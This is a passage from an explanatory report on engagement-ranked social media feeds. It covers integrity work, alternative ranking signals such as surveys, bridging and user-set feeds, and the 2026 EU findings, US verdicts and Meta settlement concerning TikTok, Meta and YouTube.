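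That is right if the classifier recognises the rumour. Otherwise the rumour stays at the top with 50 points. Cunningham would improve the classifier, but Facebook handles posts in more than 100 languages, and a new hoax may have finished spreading before anyone has labelled an example. Changing γ₂ works immediately and in every language.

Changing the objective also affects what people produce. In the earlier example of a creator who earns 3 from bait and 1 from quality, the platform had to catch two-thirds of the bait for quality to earn as much. If new weights reduce the return on bait to 1.5, catching one-third is enough. A better metric therefore reduces the share of bait that an integrity team has to catch.

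Changing the feed's ranking weights can't replace the integrity team, because drug dealers and people grooming children for abuse will use the platform whatever the feed rewards, and the platform can only deal with them by finding them. New weights can also do harm, as they did to high-quality publishers when Facebook changed how it treated politics. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a wider fall in the visibility of news to Facebook's algorithm changes in those years.

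Patching can't do much about harm spread thinly over millions of permitted posts. A feed with slightly too many quarrels, or too many videos that are hard to stop watching, may not contain a single post that a reviewer would demote. Only changing the objective can address that problem. The change has to cover the success metric as well as the ranking formula, or other teams will be rewarded for undoing it.

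### Meta since January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States and replace it with notes written by users. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* reported, based on unnamed sources and an internal document, that Meta had also told its ranking teams to stop demoting misinformation in the United States. Meta declined to comment on that report, but it had said publicly that it demoted too many posts on suspicion, and that it was removing most of those demotions and would require greater confidence for the rest.

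Meta turned off a classifier that estimated how likely a fact-checker was to call a post false, although exploiters had not defeated it. The classifier used signs such as disbelieving comments and whether the page had shared false news before. Meta's own analyses had found that such classifiers could reduce the reach of hoaxes by more than 90%. If that figure applies only to hoaxes the classifier recognised, and it recognised half of them, the total reach of hoaxes would have fallen by about 45%, which is still a large effect.

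Early figures showed that erroneous removals halved after Meta's moderation pullback, while total removals in some categories fell by as much as 50%, according to EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals*. If both halve, each removal is as likely to be wrong as before. Social Media Today similarly points out that a company that enforces less will inevitably make fewer mistakes. Meta has since published its error rate, and by mid-2026 about 9% of its removals on Facebook were wrong, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

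Violent and graphic content has become more common on Facebook. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* reports that its prevalence rose in the first quarter of 2025 from a range with a low end of 0.06%. Prevalence reached 0.19–0.20% in the third quarter, fell to 0.15–0.16% in the fourth and was 0.20–0.21%, or about one view in 500, in the second quarter of 2026.

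The January 2025 changes may not explain all of that rise. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes that quarter's increase to changes the company had made, but Meta attributed the next increase largely to new training for the people who label the samples, and the 2026 increase to world events. Outsiders can't check any of these explanations.

These figures also don't measure the spread of hoaxes, which switching off the misinformation demotions should affect most. Comparing prevalence before and after the change reveals little about hateful posts either, because in January 2025 Meta also began to allow some dehumanising speech about immigrants and transgender people. A post that no longer breaks a rule isn't counted, even if just as many people see it.

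Information about staffing is patchy. According to news reports collected in Accountable Tech's *Facebook Election Backsliding*, about 60 people worked mainly on elections in 2022, down from 300, though others worked on them part-time. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Paul, 2026) reports that Meta laid off 10% of its employees in May 2026, but that figure doesn't show how many of those laid off worked on integrity.

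Meta is also replacing people who review content, a separate job from building classifiers or proposing new weights. Citing an Axios story, Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* that AI did half of this reviewing by June 2026 and that the company planned to replace 90% of its review staff.

AI may do some of this work better. Meta credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. But Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that the company would also use AI to measure prevalence. If similar models both remove posts and label the samples, a kind of post they miss will stay in the feed and be missing from the figures. Meta would need people to label some of the samples independently to learn how often this happens.

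## Ranking on other signals than engagement

To reward something besides engagement, a platform's feed needs another signal that a program can compute for every post. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, a 2024 paper by the former Facebook employee Tom Cunningham and nine co-authors, reviews the candidates. It combines public and leaked evidence with reports from the 18 participants in a one-day workshop, who came from platforms, universities and an institute.

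A new signal usually becomes one more term in the weighted sum. Under Facebook's 2018 point values, post A, which users would probably like, scored 0.16, and post B, which was more likely to draw comments, scored 0.43. Suppose a model also predicts a 60% chance that the user would call A worth their time, and a 30% chance for B. If a yes is worth w points, A scores 0.16 + 0.6w and B scores 0.43 + 0.3w. A ranks first when w is above 0.9, so a yes needs to count for only about as much as a like.

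But the platform gives up 270 points of MSI for every 1,000 people who see A instead of B, so the change will look like a failure if the company still judges launches by MSI.

### Predicting survey answers

Facebook asks some users whether a post was worth their time, and YouTube asks some viewers what they thought of a video. Each platform asks about a small random sample of views, then trains a model on the answers to predict what everyone else would say. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop used such surveys.

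Users' survey answers contain information that engagement doesn't. An internal Facebook analysis in 2020 found that users rated the most widely seen posts "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often. In a 15-day test that year, Facebook added predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to its ranking of political posts. Views of misinformation fell by 12%, although the question doesn't mention accuracy.

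Surveys are also harder for producers to exploit. Suppose a troll farm controls 1,000 fake accounts, and the platform shows a survey after one view in 10,000. The farm can give its newest post 1,000 likes within minutes, but if each account views the post once, the farm will probably not receive any surveys.

A cleverer farm would try to fool the model that predicts readers' survey answers. If the model has learned that people value long posts with links to newspapers, the farm can pad its posts and add links. This may work for a while, but the platform keeps surveying real readers, and the model learns from their answers that they don't value these posts. A model that predicts comments instead learns from successful bait to expect more comments on similar posts.

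The main weakness of surveys is that they yield so few answers. One platform reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between its model's predictions and people's actual answers. If both are normally distributed and the platform shows the 10% of posts with the highest predicted scores, it gets a fifth of the benefit that perfect predictions would give. The model may be better than this suggests, because people's answers vary with their mood, which no model could predict. Its accuracy differs between subjects, such as cats and politics, so a platform may need extra surveys on some subjects.

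Surveying a random sample of users avoids one bias of engagement data, that a small group of very active users supplies most of the likes and comments. It doesn't correct for differences between people who answer and people who skip the question. Workshop participants also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale when the question was whether something was "worth your time", since that is a low bar. YouTube tried to spread the answers out by offering one negative option and four positive ones, up to "absolutely outstanding".

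Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can exploit this sensitivity to wording by trying different questions until it finds an innocuous one that justifies a controversial demotion. Former employees have claimed that Facebook chose "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, Facebook was using the survey to support a judgement it had already made, though society may well benefit from such a question.

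In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking on surveys makes people more likely to return to a platform. Meta has since published some in *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), which describes a survey-based model for Facebook's short videos. Meta says the model shows people more niche, high-quality videos and has raised engagement, retention and satisfaction, but that sparse data and bias are still problems.

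This is encouraging, but Meta was testing its own product. A company that mostly launches changes that raise engagement will also mostly publish results from surveys that raise engagement, so we are less likely to hear about a survey question that improved the feed but reduced viewing time by 1%.

### Quality ratings

A quality rating is a score for a post or its source that is the same for every viewer. It can come from paid raters, a classifier trained on their judgements, or a fixed rule. For example, Facebook has scored websites by how central they are in the network of links, as Google's PageRank does. Platforms can add the rating to the ranking score or use it to exclude posts. According to a Lawfare article co-written by Instagram staff, Instagram makes sensationalist or misleading posts ineligible for recommendation.

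Quality often conflicts with predicted engagement, so ranking on quality tends to lose clicks at first. Facebook measured this by leaving out most of its ranking's quality terms, the most important of which were those against clickbait and websites stuffed with adverts, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active.

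YouTube had a similar experience when it demoted videos it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than among users without the change. Platforms typically test a launch for one or two weeks, and a test that short would have made both improvements look like mistakes.

These are only two cases, and the YouTube figures come from one of its executives. But the cases fit what happened on Bluesky, where users of the feed that demoted toxic posts enjoyed the platform more after the election.

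Producers can game a rating once they know what raises it. LinkedIn promotes posts that its model predicts will share "knowledge and advice", which gives members a reason to present everyday anecdotes as professional lessons. Site owners can buy links to make their sites look central, as spammers do in web search. Gaming a rating takes more work than posting engagement bait, such as asking readers to name the worst film ever made, but a rating is the same for everyone, so a producer who succeeds benefits in every user's feed. Politicians can also benefit if they persuade the company to change the rating.

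### Return visits

Retention is how much people keep coming back, and companies usually measure it by counting daily users. Cunningham argues in *Ranking by Engagement* (2023) that platforms' leaders already care about retention more than anything else and would generally give up a lot of engagement for more daily users. Engagement-ranked feeds retain users better than chronological ones, which is one reason companies keep them.

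A return visit is hard to attribute to any particular post. If Juan sees 200 posts on Monday and opens the app again on Tuesday, he may be coming back for Saanvi's running videos or because of a notification. *Save, Revisit, Retain* describes a method for Pinterest's search recommendations that handles this by linking each item a user saves to their later visits to it, though those visits may come weeks after the save.

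A platform can instead try different ranking weights and see which bring more people back, but the tests need a very large number of users. Suppose 70% of users return on a given day and new weights would raise this to 70.1%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the platform needs about 3.3 million users in each group. It can run only a few such tests, each lasting months, so it can't try many combinations of weights.

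Platforms therefore often look for types of engagement that correlate with retention. Workshop participants reported that actions that take more time or effort, such as a long comment or a bookmark, tend to predict retention better. In 2012 YouTube stopped ranking by clicks alone and started to count watch time as well. Clicks fell at first, but the company reported that more people came back in the long run.

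Another method is to ask users whether they would return for similar content. In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and their colleagues at Meta found that answers to this question predicted whether users would return the next day better than answers about immediate satisfaction did. They then used predicted answers to adjust scores in the final stage of ranking, and report that in large A/B tests this raised engagement and retention and reduced exposure to low-quality content. But next-day return may not reflect the effects of a bad feed if those take two years to show.

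A troll farm would struggle to fake retention, because it would have to bring real people back. A genuine producer can raise it by ending a video just before the result and promising the rest tomorrow. The company can exploit the metric even more easily, by sending more notifications or rewarding people for opening the app every day. Retention is also more the company's goal than the user's. In the potato chips model, people keep visiting as long as a visit has any value to them.

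A platform could aim for users' satisfaction or well-being directly, but ranking changes rarely move these measures enough to guide decisions. Facebook's switch to ranking by "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) was one of its largest changes ever, yet in a 2018 test it raised the share of people reporting the highest satisfaction by only 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in well-being between users who had the new ranking and those who had gone six months without it.

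### A model in which users gain a lot for a few clicks

A company that plans ahead should be willing to lose some clicks now to learn what a user would love. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) uses a mathematical model to estimate how much users could gain from this.

In each round of the model, the platform shows the user two posts. The user picks the better one, or ignores both and does something else, which is worth 0 on average. Popular posts are worth 1 on average to everybody. Niche posts, for example about restoring harpsichords, are worth −1 on average to most people but are very valuable to a small share p of users:

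average value of a niche post to a fan = (1 − p)/p

If one user in 1,000 is a fan, a niche post is worth 999 to that user and an average of 0 across all users. The value of each option also varies randomly from round to round, so people who dislike harpsichords sometimes pick a post about them anyway.

When fans of niche posts are rare enough, the platform gets the most engagement by always showing everyone two popular posts. Users then pick one of them in 84.5% of rounds. Besbes and colleagues compare this with a policy that starts by showing one popular post and one niche post. The platform keeps showing both types as long as the user picks the niche post, and switches permanently to popular posts the first time the user doesn't.

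During the test, someone who isn't a fan picks a post in only 75.5% of rounds. But the test lasts 1.1 rounds on average for these users, so the loss hardly matters to a platform that plans for the long term. The table shows the results of testing as fans become extremely rare. The discount factor is the weight the platform gives to each round relative to the one before, and a factor of 0.99 roughly corresponds to planning for 100 rounds.

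| Discount factor | Change in engagement | Change in value to users |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (only the present round counts) | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |

Engagement doesn't reflect the size of this gain because it measures whether people choose a post, not how much they value it. A harpsichord fan would have clicked on something in 84.5% of rounds anyway, so discovering their passion adds at most 15.5 clicks per 100 rounds, even though it makes the feed much more valuable to them.

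The result depends heavily on the assumption about fans. In the formula, halving the number of fans roughly doubles each fan's gain, so the total stays about the same however few there are. With one fan in 1,000, that person's feed becomes about 500 times as valuable and the other 999 people's feeds get very slightly worse, so nobody gets the average gain of 53%. In this example, with a discount factor of 0.99, testing also raises engagement if more than about one user in 160 is a fan, so there is no conflict.

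Showing two posts at once also matters, because users who dislike harpsichords can still choose the popular post. On an app that shows one video at a time, a test round would cut such a user's chance of watching from 73% to 27%.

Besbes and colleagues relax some of their assumptions in simulations where the platform doesn't know how much people value anything. It shows each user both types of post for a fixed number of rounds, then settles on whichever type the user picked more often. When few people liked the niche posts, value to users still rose substantially, with a tiny loss of engagement.

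But the model still assumes that people choose what is best for them. Someone who can't stop eating potato chips would count as someone who values them highly. The model also leaves out producers who adapt to the ranking. In practice, a page that a user can't resist clicking once during the test could be mistaken for a new interest.

Field experiments on cleaner feeds are compatible with the model because they removed posts that people found hard to resist, whereas the model is about adding posts that some people love. Hiding toxic posts for six weeks reduced time on Facebook by about 9%, far more than the 0.12% reduction in the model. A platform can't make the larger loss negligible by learning quickly, since the tempting posts are missing from every visit.

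On YouTube, the loss lasted for weeks and then turned into a gain, probably because people who liked the feed better used it more. The model can't produce this effect because its users return every round, however bad the feed is. The toxicity experiment, at six weeks, may have been too short for the effect to appear. The model gives platforms a good reason to show people unusual posts now and then, but it can't be used to estimate what platforms would lose by demoting insults.

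### Approval from opposing sides

Bridging means ranking a post higher when people who usually disagree with each other both approve of it. Suppose 100 people from each of two political camps see two posts. An attack on the government gets 50 likes from one camp and 2 from the other, while a guide to a new tax rule gets 20 from each. If the platform ranks posts by total likes, the attack ranks first, with 52 likes to the guide's 40. If it ranks each post by the number of likes from whichever camp liked it less, the guide ranks first, with 20 to the attack's 2.

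An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments that drew engagement from a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality than those that appealed to one side. Their language was more helpful and respectful, for instance. Twitter uses a similar idea in Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, which attaches users' corrections to misleading tweets. Its researchers reported that notes supported by diverse users were rated more helpful and did more to correct false beliefs. However, comments and corrections are easier to judge by a common standard than a feed of jokes, news and family photos.

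The biggest drawback is that some true and important posts please only one side. An accurate report about a minister who took bribes may get no likes at all from the minister's supporters. The platform also has to infer which camp each user belongs to, and many people would rather it didn't.

Faking bridging requires convincing accounts in both camps. To make the attack on the government score as high as the tax guide, an operator would need 18 accounts that behave like members of the camp that disliked it. That is harder than buying 18 random likes, but a patient operator could do it. Real partisans can game the rule more easily by agreeing not to like anything that embarrasses their side, which gives each camp a veto over such posts.

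Bridging would also do little to stop a troll farm that copies popular memes about puppies, because people on both sides like them. It removes the reward for provoking half the audience but adds little reward for originality or effort.

### Feeds that users configure

The most direct way to find out what people want from a feed is to let them set it up, but on most platforms only a few percent of users use any control other than the follow button. Meta found in 2021 that 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on themselves, while 35% kept them hidden when that was the default. For most people, the default therefore matters much more than the available options.

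Even rarely used controls can improve the feed for everyone if a model learns from them. In 2022 Facebook used signals such as clicks on the small X in the corner of a post to predict which posts people would dislike. Ranking on these predictions led to a 3.3% increase in a measure of how worthwhile users found posts, and cut the prevalence of "viral inflammatory content" by 8–10%. Groups of users can abuse such controls by coordinating to hide or report an opponent's posts. Some platforms therefore limit how much these signals count, or give less weight to users they don't trust.

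Language models allow much more detailed controls. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets people rank their own X feeds by 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. GPT-4o scores how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. Users set a slider for each value between −1 (as little as possible) and 1 (as much as possible), and the program multiplies each score by its slider setting and adds up the results. A post that scores 6 for caring gains 6 points if the user has set caring to 1 and loses 6 if they have set it to −1.

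In the first experiment, 141 Americans saw their ordinary feed beside one ranked by a value that mattered to them. They identified the value-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing. In the second, 250 people set the sliders themselves. They recognised the resulting feed 73% of the time if they had moved one slider and about 62% if they had moved more.

The researchers then studied 188 feeds from the 47 people who could move all 19 sliders. The average rank correlation with X's own order was 0.06, or almost no relationship. But their formula ignored X's ranking except to break ties, and sorting the same posts alphabetically would probably also have given a correlation near zero. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the low correlation as a sign that current ranking doesn't reflect the values users want to see.

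The experiments also didn't measure which feed people preferred. Someone can ask for a feed full of tradition and humility, recognise it when they see it, and still find it dull. Everyone took part in a single session, so nobody knows whether they would have kept using their new feed.

In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 400 Americans to type a description of a feed they would like, and then to try again. Half made their second attempt in an interview with a language model, with questions about the feed's purpose, its topics and the qualities of a good post. One participant had asked for news about "my community", and the interview established that this meant northeast Ohio. The other half got written advice on what to think about.

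Software then built a feed from each of a person's two descriptions, using up to 20,000 Bluesky posts. Among people who were interviewed, 48% preferred the feed from the interview, 29% preferred the one from their first description and 23% had no preference. They liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and 50% in the other. Written advice made no significant difference.

The interview therefore helps people explain what they want. But the study didn't include an ordinary engagement-ranked feed, so it can't show that people would prefer the interview feed to one. Participants may also have guessed which feed they had worked harder on and rated it generously. Some found the interview feed repetitive because the interview had made their request too narrow.

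The method is slow and expensive because a language model has to check thousands of posts for each feed, which took up to five minutes. People who won't change a setting are also unlikely to complete an interview, unless the app offers one when they join.

Producers can't easily write one post that suits thousands of different personal feeds. But the language model scores a post by its content, and in the experiments on values the score didn't depend on who wrote it. A T-shirt seller could score higher on caring by adding a line about loving your neighbour to every advert. Users can also misuse custom feeds. Popowski and colleagues warn that somebody could publish a feed that gathers posts by vulnerable people so that others can harass them.

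### Whether a new metric only moves the gap

All these signals are still proxies, and people can exploit every one of them, so Backstrom's claim that any optimisation gets exploited still holds. But changing the metric can make bait less rewarding, and so reduce the share of it that an integrity team has to catch.

The creator in the earlier example earns 3 from bait and 1 from quality, so the integrity team has to catch two-thirds of bait to make the returns equal. If the platform gives two-thirds of the weight to predicted survey answers, on which bait earns 0 and quality earns 1, both earn 1 in total even if the team catches no bait. If creators then learn to fool the survey model well enough that bait earns 0.6 on it before weighting, bait's total return rises to 1.4, and the team has to catch about 29% of bait to make the returns equal again.

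Ranking on a survey makes the survey less useful as a check. If more people say that posts are worth their time after a platform starts ranking on that answer, the feed may have improved, or producers may have learned what the model ranks highly. To tell the difference, the platform needs a separate question that doesn't affect ranking or anyone's bonus.

New signals do less to limit exploitation by the company, which still writes the survey questions, sets the weights and decides what to launch. Meta's two published survey models both raised engagement, so the company didn't have to choose between its users' answers and its own metrics. These results don't show what Meta would do if a survey model made people happier but permanently reduced the time they spent on the app.

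## What courts and regulators demand

A company may reject a change that makes users happier if it permanently reduces time spent on its app, but courts and regulators can try to force the company to make it. In 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, told TikTok and Meta to change how they recommend posts. A Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent, and Meta agreed to pay about $17 billion to settle claims by 47 US states.

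### Two legal routes

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks their design creates and to take effective steps to reduce them. The Commission can therefore act against a platform for a careless risk assessment or ineffective safeguards, without proving that the platform made a particular person ill.

The Commission starts by issuing preliminary findings. According to IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026), the company can then examine the evidence and reply in writing, and the Commission consults the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission confirms these findings, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Duffy's *Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive design' may violate European law, EU Commission finds* reports that Meta's maximum fine could be more than $12 billion.

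The Commission does impose fines, though so far much smaller ones. Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026) reports that the Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025. The Commission is also slow. Cecilia Isola, a researcher quoted in Stokel-Walker's *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026), pointed to earlier cases in which the later stages took a year or more.

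In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Parents can't successfully sue Instagram just because a stranger's video upset their daughter. Plaintiffs therefore base their claims on what the company itself did, such as making a feed that never ends, and on what it told the public about the risks.

The states used both arguments against Meta. According to a law scholar's article in DT Next, they alleged that Meta's internal research had linked Instagram to depression, anxiety and worries about body image among young people, and that the company played down these risks in public. They said this broke state consumer protection laws.

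### What the Commission wants changed

The Commission issued three sets of findings in 2026 that concern recommendations. All three were still preliminary in early November.

| Date | Service | Main objection | Change wanted in the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Features that encourage compulsive use | Adapt the recommender system |
| July | Facebook and Instagram | Features that encourage compulsive use | Make it "less engagement-oriented" |
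| 6 November | TikTok's For You feed | Endless similar videos on sensitive subjects | Rely more on explicit preferences and stop using viewing time |

The first two findings were mostly about infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026) says TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. It also says TikTok's screen-time tools are too easy to dismiss. Its only comment on ranking is that TikTok should adapt its recommender.

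The November finding is much more specific. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes "rabbit holes", in which a user who interacts with videos about sadness or body image is shown more and more of them. The Commission wants TikTok to "disable viewing time as an indicator to recommend content", as quoted in Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*. Some reports described a weaker demand, that TikTok rely less on viewing time.

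The Commission's reason is that TikTok's algorithm gives viewing time more weight than users' explicit requests to see less of something (Society for Computers & Law, *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny*). Suppose a girl taps "not interested" on a video about dieting, then watches the next one to the end because she finds it hard to look away. The algorithm gives her watching more weight than her request. Martin's *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* (2026), the fullest account of the case, reports that, according to the Commission, the "not interested" button stops working after a while and refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

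Investigators analysed about 20,000 videos with help from psychologists and psychiatrists. They chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, including "what I eat in a day" videos. Officials said such videos could seem harmless individually but do damage through repetition. An integrity team would have no reason to demote any one of them, so reducing this harm requires changing the ranking itself.

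The Commission's distrust of viewing time fits earlier evidence that people give some unpleasant posts attention without approving of them. But the Commission keeps its testing methods secret, so outsiders can't yet judge how often TikTok's feed creates rabbit holes or how many users fall into them.

TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" and said it gives users direct and intuitive control over what they see, according to Boston 25 News' *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*. It had called the February findings "categorically false". Meta also rejected the July findings, and its spokesman told Duffy that the findings took no account of its Teen Accounts, which let parents block Instagram at night and limit use to as little as 15 minutes a day.

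Such tools help only if people find and use them. Duffy cites a report by researchers at New York University and Northeastern University, who found that 66% of Instagram's youth safety tools either didn't work or were too hard for a young person to find. They also criticised how easily teenagers could dismiss Instagram's time reminders. Meta replied that the reminders were meant to leave the decision to the user unless a parent had set a strict limit, and were working as intended.

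### The Los Angeles verdict

In March 2026, a state court jury in Los Angeles returned the first verdict in the thousands of American lawsuits over social media addiction. It found that Meta and YouTube had negligently designed their products and had contributed to a girl's mental health problems. It awarded her $6 million, of which Meta owes $4.2 million and Google, YouTube's owner, $1.8 million. Meta is appealing.

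These sums are trivial for companies of this size, but a thousand similar awards would total $6 billion. The verdict also tests whether the design argument can overcome Section 230. The trial judge had ruled that it could, because the claims concerned "product design and other non-speech issues".

The verdict is weak evidence about engagement ranking. It concerns one young woman, and the plaintiffs challenged recommendations together with infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications. An engineer at YouTube couldn't tell from the award which of these to change, or whether changing the ranking alone would have prevented the harm.

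These cases had still not produced a second verdict by the end of October. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* reports that the next two young people chosen for trial settled or dropped their claims, and that the first school district chosen settled with all the companies. Meta then settled with two more teenagers around the start of their trial, which left Snap, Snapchat's parent company, as the only defendant. The companies deny designing their platforms to addict young people and say they have acted to make the platforms safe.

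A lawsuit over public statements has led to a far larger penalty. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion after a jury found that it had misled Facebook users about the privacy of their data and the company's handling of hate speech. Meta said it would appeal. The case wasn't about ranking, but it gives platforms a reason to be careful about what they promise their integrity teams can do.

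### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta and the states settled on 26 August 2026, shortly after the states' case went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) puts the total at $17 billion, while The Korea Times says it could reach $18 billion. DT Next reports that Meta must pay about $12.7 billion over ten years and that about $5.3 billion more depends on its competitors, which together make about $18 billion.

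Meta didn't admit wrongdoing. When it announced the deal, the settlement still needed approval from the federal judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers.

For users under 18 in the participating states, Facebook and Instagram would have a combined default limit of two hours a day across all of a user's accounts, which only a parent could lift. Meta would block the apps between midnight and 6 a.m. and silence notifications during school hours, except those for direct messages. It would also show teenagers a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous scrolling and hide like counts unless they chose to see them.

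The settlement affects ranking much less. Teenagers could choose a feed that isn't personalised, but the ranked feed would remain the default. Few people change such settings, so the optional feed will probably affect far fewer teenagers than the two-hour limit.

Meta has promised to keep the daily limit and night block for five years, or for ten years with stricter defaults if YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections. The $5.3 billion also depends on those companies joining and making matching payments. Meta has a commercial interest in this condition, since a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. The condition also addresses a real problem, because a limit on one company's apps may move the scrolling elsewhere, as hiding toxic posts on Facebook did.

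The redesign probably matters more to Meta than the money. Even $18 billion over ten years is $1.8 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's annual revenue, judging by Duffy's figure for the largest possible EU fine. A feed that teenagers can't open at night could affect its business for much longer.

The settlement also means the public will see only part of the record in Oakland, where documents and testimony had begun to reveal Meta's research on young users and how its lawyers dealt with the findings. This makes it harder to find out what the company was optimising. An internal target for time spent would be direct evidence, but outsiders who see only the product have to guess.

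Martin describes an internal TikTok review, reported by Bloomberg, which showed that the company had kept about 10% of its users in a control group that didn't receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. The group included Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review doesn't establish that the changes would have saved him. Platforms need control groups to learn whether a safeguard works, but a company that already expects a safeguard to protect people has a much weaker excuse for withholding it from millions of them for long.

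### Whether design can be separated from speech

Mike Masnick has long criticised Meta but thinks the verdicts against it are dangerous. In Techdirt's *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), he asks readers to imagine Instagram with the same infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations, but only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would be addicted, so the harm must come from the content, for which the platform isn't liable under Section 230.

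Masnick also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who argues that a platform's settings are editorial decisions about how to present other people's posts. Every forum has to put its posts in some order, even if only newest first. If a court can call that order a defective design, Section 230 protects very little.

The paint example shows that the harm requires content, but design may still contribute, because a girl who sees one dieting video a month is also unlikely to come to harm. The Commission's case depends on the combination of content and design, since its officials say that repetition makes otherwise harmless videos damaging.

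That case also supports part of Masnick's argument. Nobody would worry about forty videos in a row on restoring musical instruments, so a regulator who objects to forty on dieting is judging the subject as well as the repetition. Officials stressed that they weren't asking TikTok to remove anything. But an American court that ordered a platform to show fewer lawful videos about sadness would interfere with speech much more directly than one that ordered it to stop sending notifications at night.

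The objection is therefore strongest for ranking and weakest for time limits, which apply whatever the user is watching. This may help explain why the American settlement leaves the ranked feed mostly unchanged.

Masnick also worries about small sites. A plaintiff still has to persuade a jury that a design was negligent and caused harm, so a hobby forum that sorts posts by date would probably win, but it might not be able to afford the trial. Meta takes in $6 million within minutes, while an award of that size, or even the legal fees, could close a small competitor.

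The dispute is now moving to legislation. Engadget reports that Google, Meta and TikTok sued California in November 2026 over a law that bars companies from giving users under 16 access to potentially addictive features.

### Changing the metric or capping it

Of these demands, the Commission's objection to viewing time comes closest to changing what a feed optimises. According to The Straits Times' *EU tells TikTok to change ‘harmful’ For You feed*, an official admitted the EU was targeting TikTok's engagement-based business model.

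However, the demand as quoted covers only the signals TikTok uses to recommend videos, not its success metric. TikTok could remove viewing time from its formula, test a hundred sets of weights on likes, follows and shares, and still launch the set that makes people watch longest. To prevent this, the Commission would also have to examine how TikTok decides which changes to launch.

Removing viewing time would also make the remaining signals more important. Liking a video is more deliberate than watching it, but it is still engagement, and it is easier to fake. If TikTok put more weight on comments, it could repeat Facebook's experience after 2018, when publishers learned to start arguments. People who watch a lot but never press anything would probably get a worse feed, because TikTok would know very little about what they like. It could learn some of this from surveys.

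The Commission has also proposed the KIDS Act, which officials say was inspired by their TikTok investigation. As Martin describes it, the act would stop platforms from relying *solely* on engagement signals to recommend content to children. A company could satisfy a literal reading of that rule without changing much. In the earlier example, post A scored 0.16 and post B scored 0.43. If the platform adds a survey prediction worth 0.01 points, A scores 0.166 and B scores 0.433. The ranking no longer relies solely on engagement, but B still comes first. To prevent this, the rule would need to specify how much the other signals must count.

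Meta's settlement mainly limits the effects of the metric. The table shows, in minutes a day, how a two-hour limit might affect three hypothetical teenagers.

| Teenager | No limit | Two-hour limit | Limit with a more compelling feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 | 30 | 120 |
| Second | 90 | 90 | 120 |
| Third | 240 | 120 | 120 |
| Total | 360 | 240 | 360 |

The limit halves the time of the heaviest user, who may be the one harmed most. But Meta still gains from use below the limit, so it could recover all the lost minutes without breaking the rule by making the feed more compelling for the other two users.

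Rules of this kind also give platforms new metrics to optimise. Suppose a regulator measures rabbit holes by how often one dieting video directly follows another. If a girl sees 100 videos a day and 40 of them are about dieting, TikTok could reduce that measure to zero by placing other videos between them, and she would still see all 40. The prompt in Meta's settlement appears after 15 minutes of *continuous* scrolling, so how often it appears depends heavily on whether opening a comment section resets the timer.

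Commission officials told Martin that they keep their testing methods secret to prevent platforms from gaming them. But secrecy also makes it harder for a company acting in good faith to know whether it has fixed the problem, and for anyone else to check the result.

In the United States, an independent auditor will review Meta's compliance every year, but only for the first five years of the ten-year agreement. According to DT Next, the public doesn't yet know who will choose the auditor, what information the auditor will see, or what penalty Meta would face for redesigning its apps to get around the agreement while technically complying with it.

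## Chatbots trained on user approval

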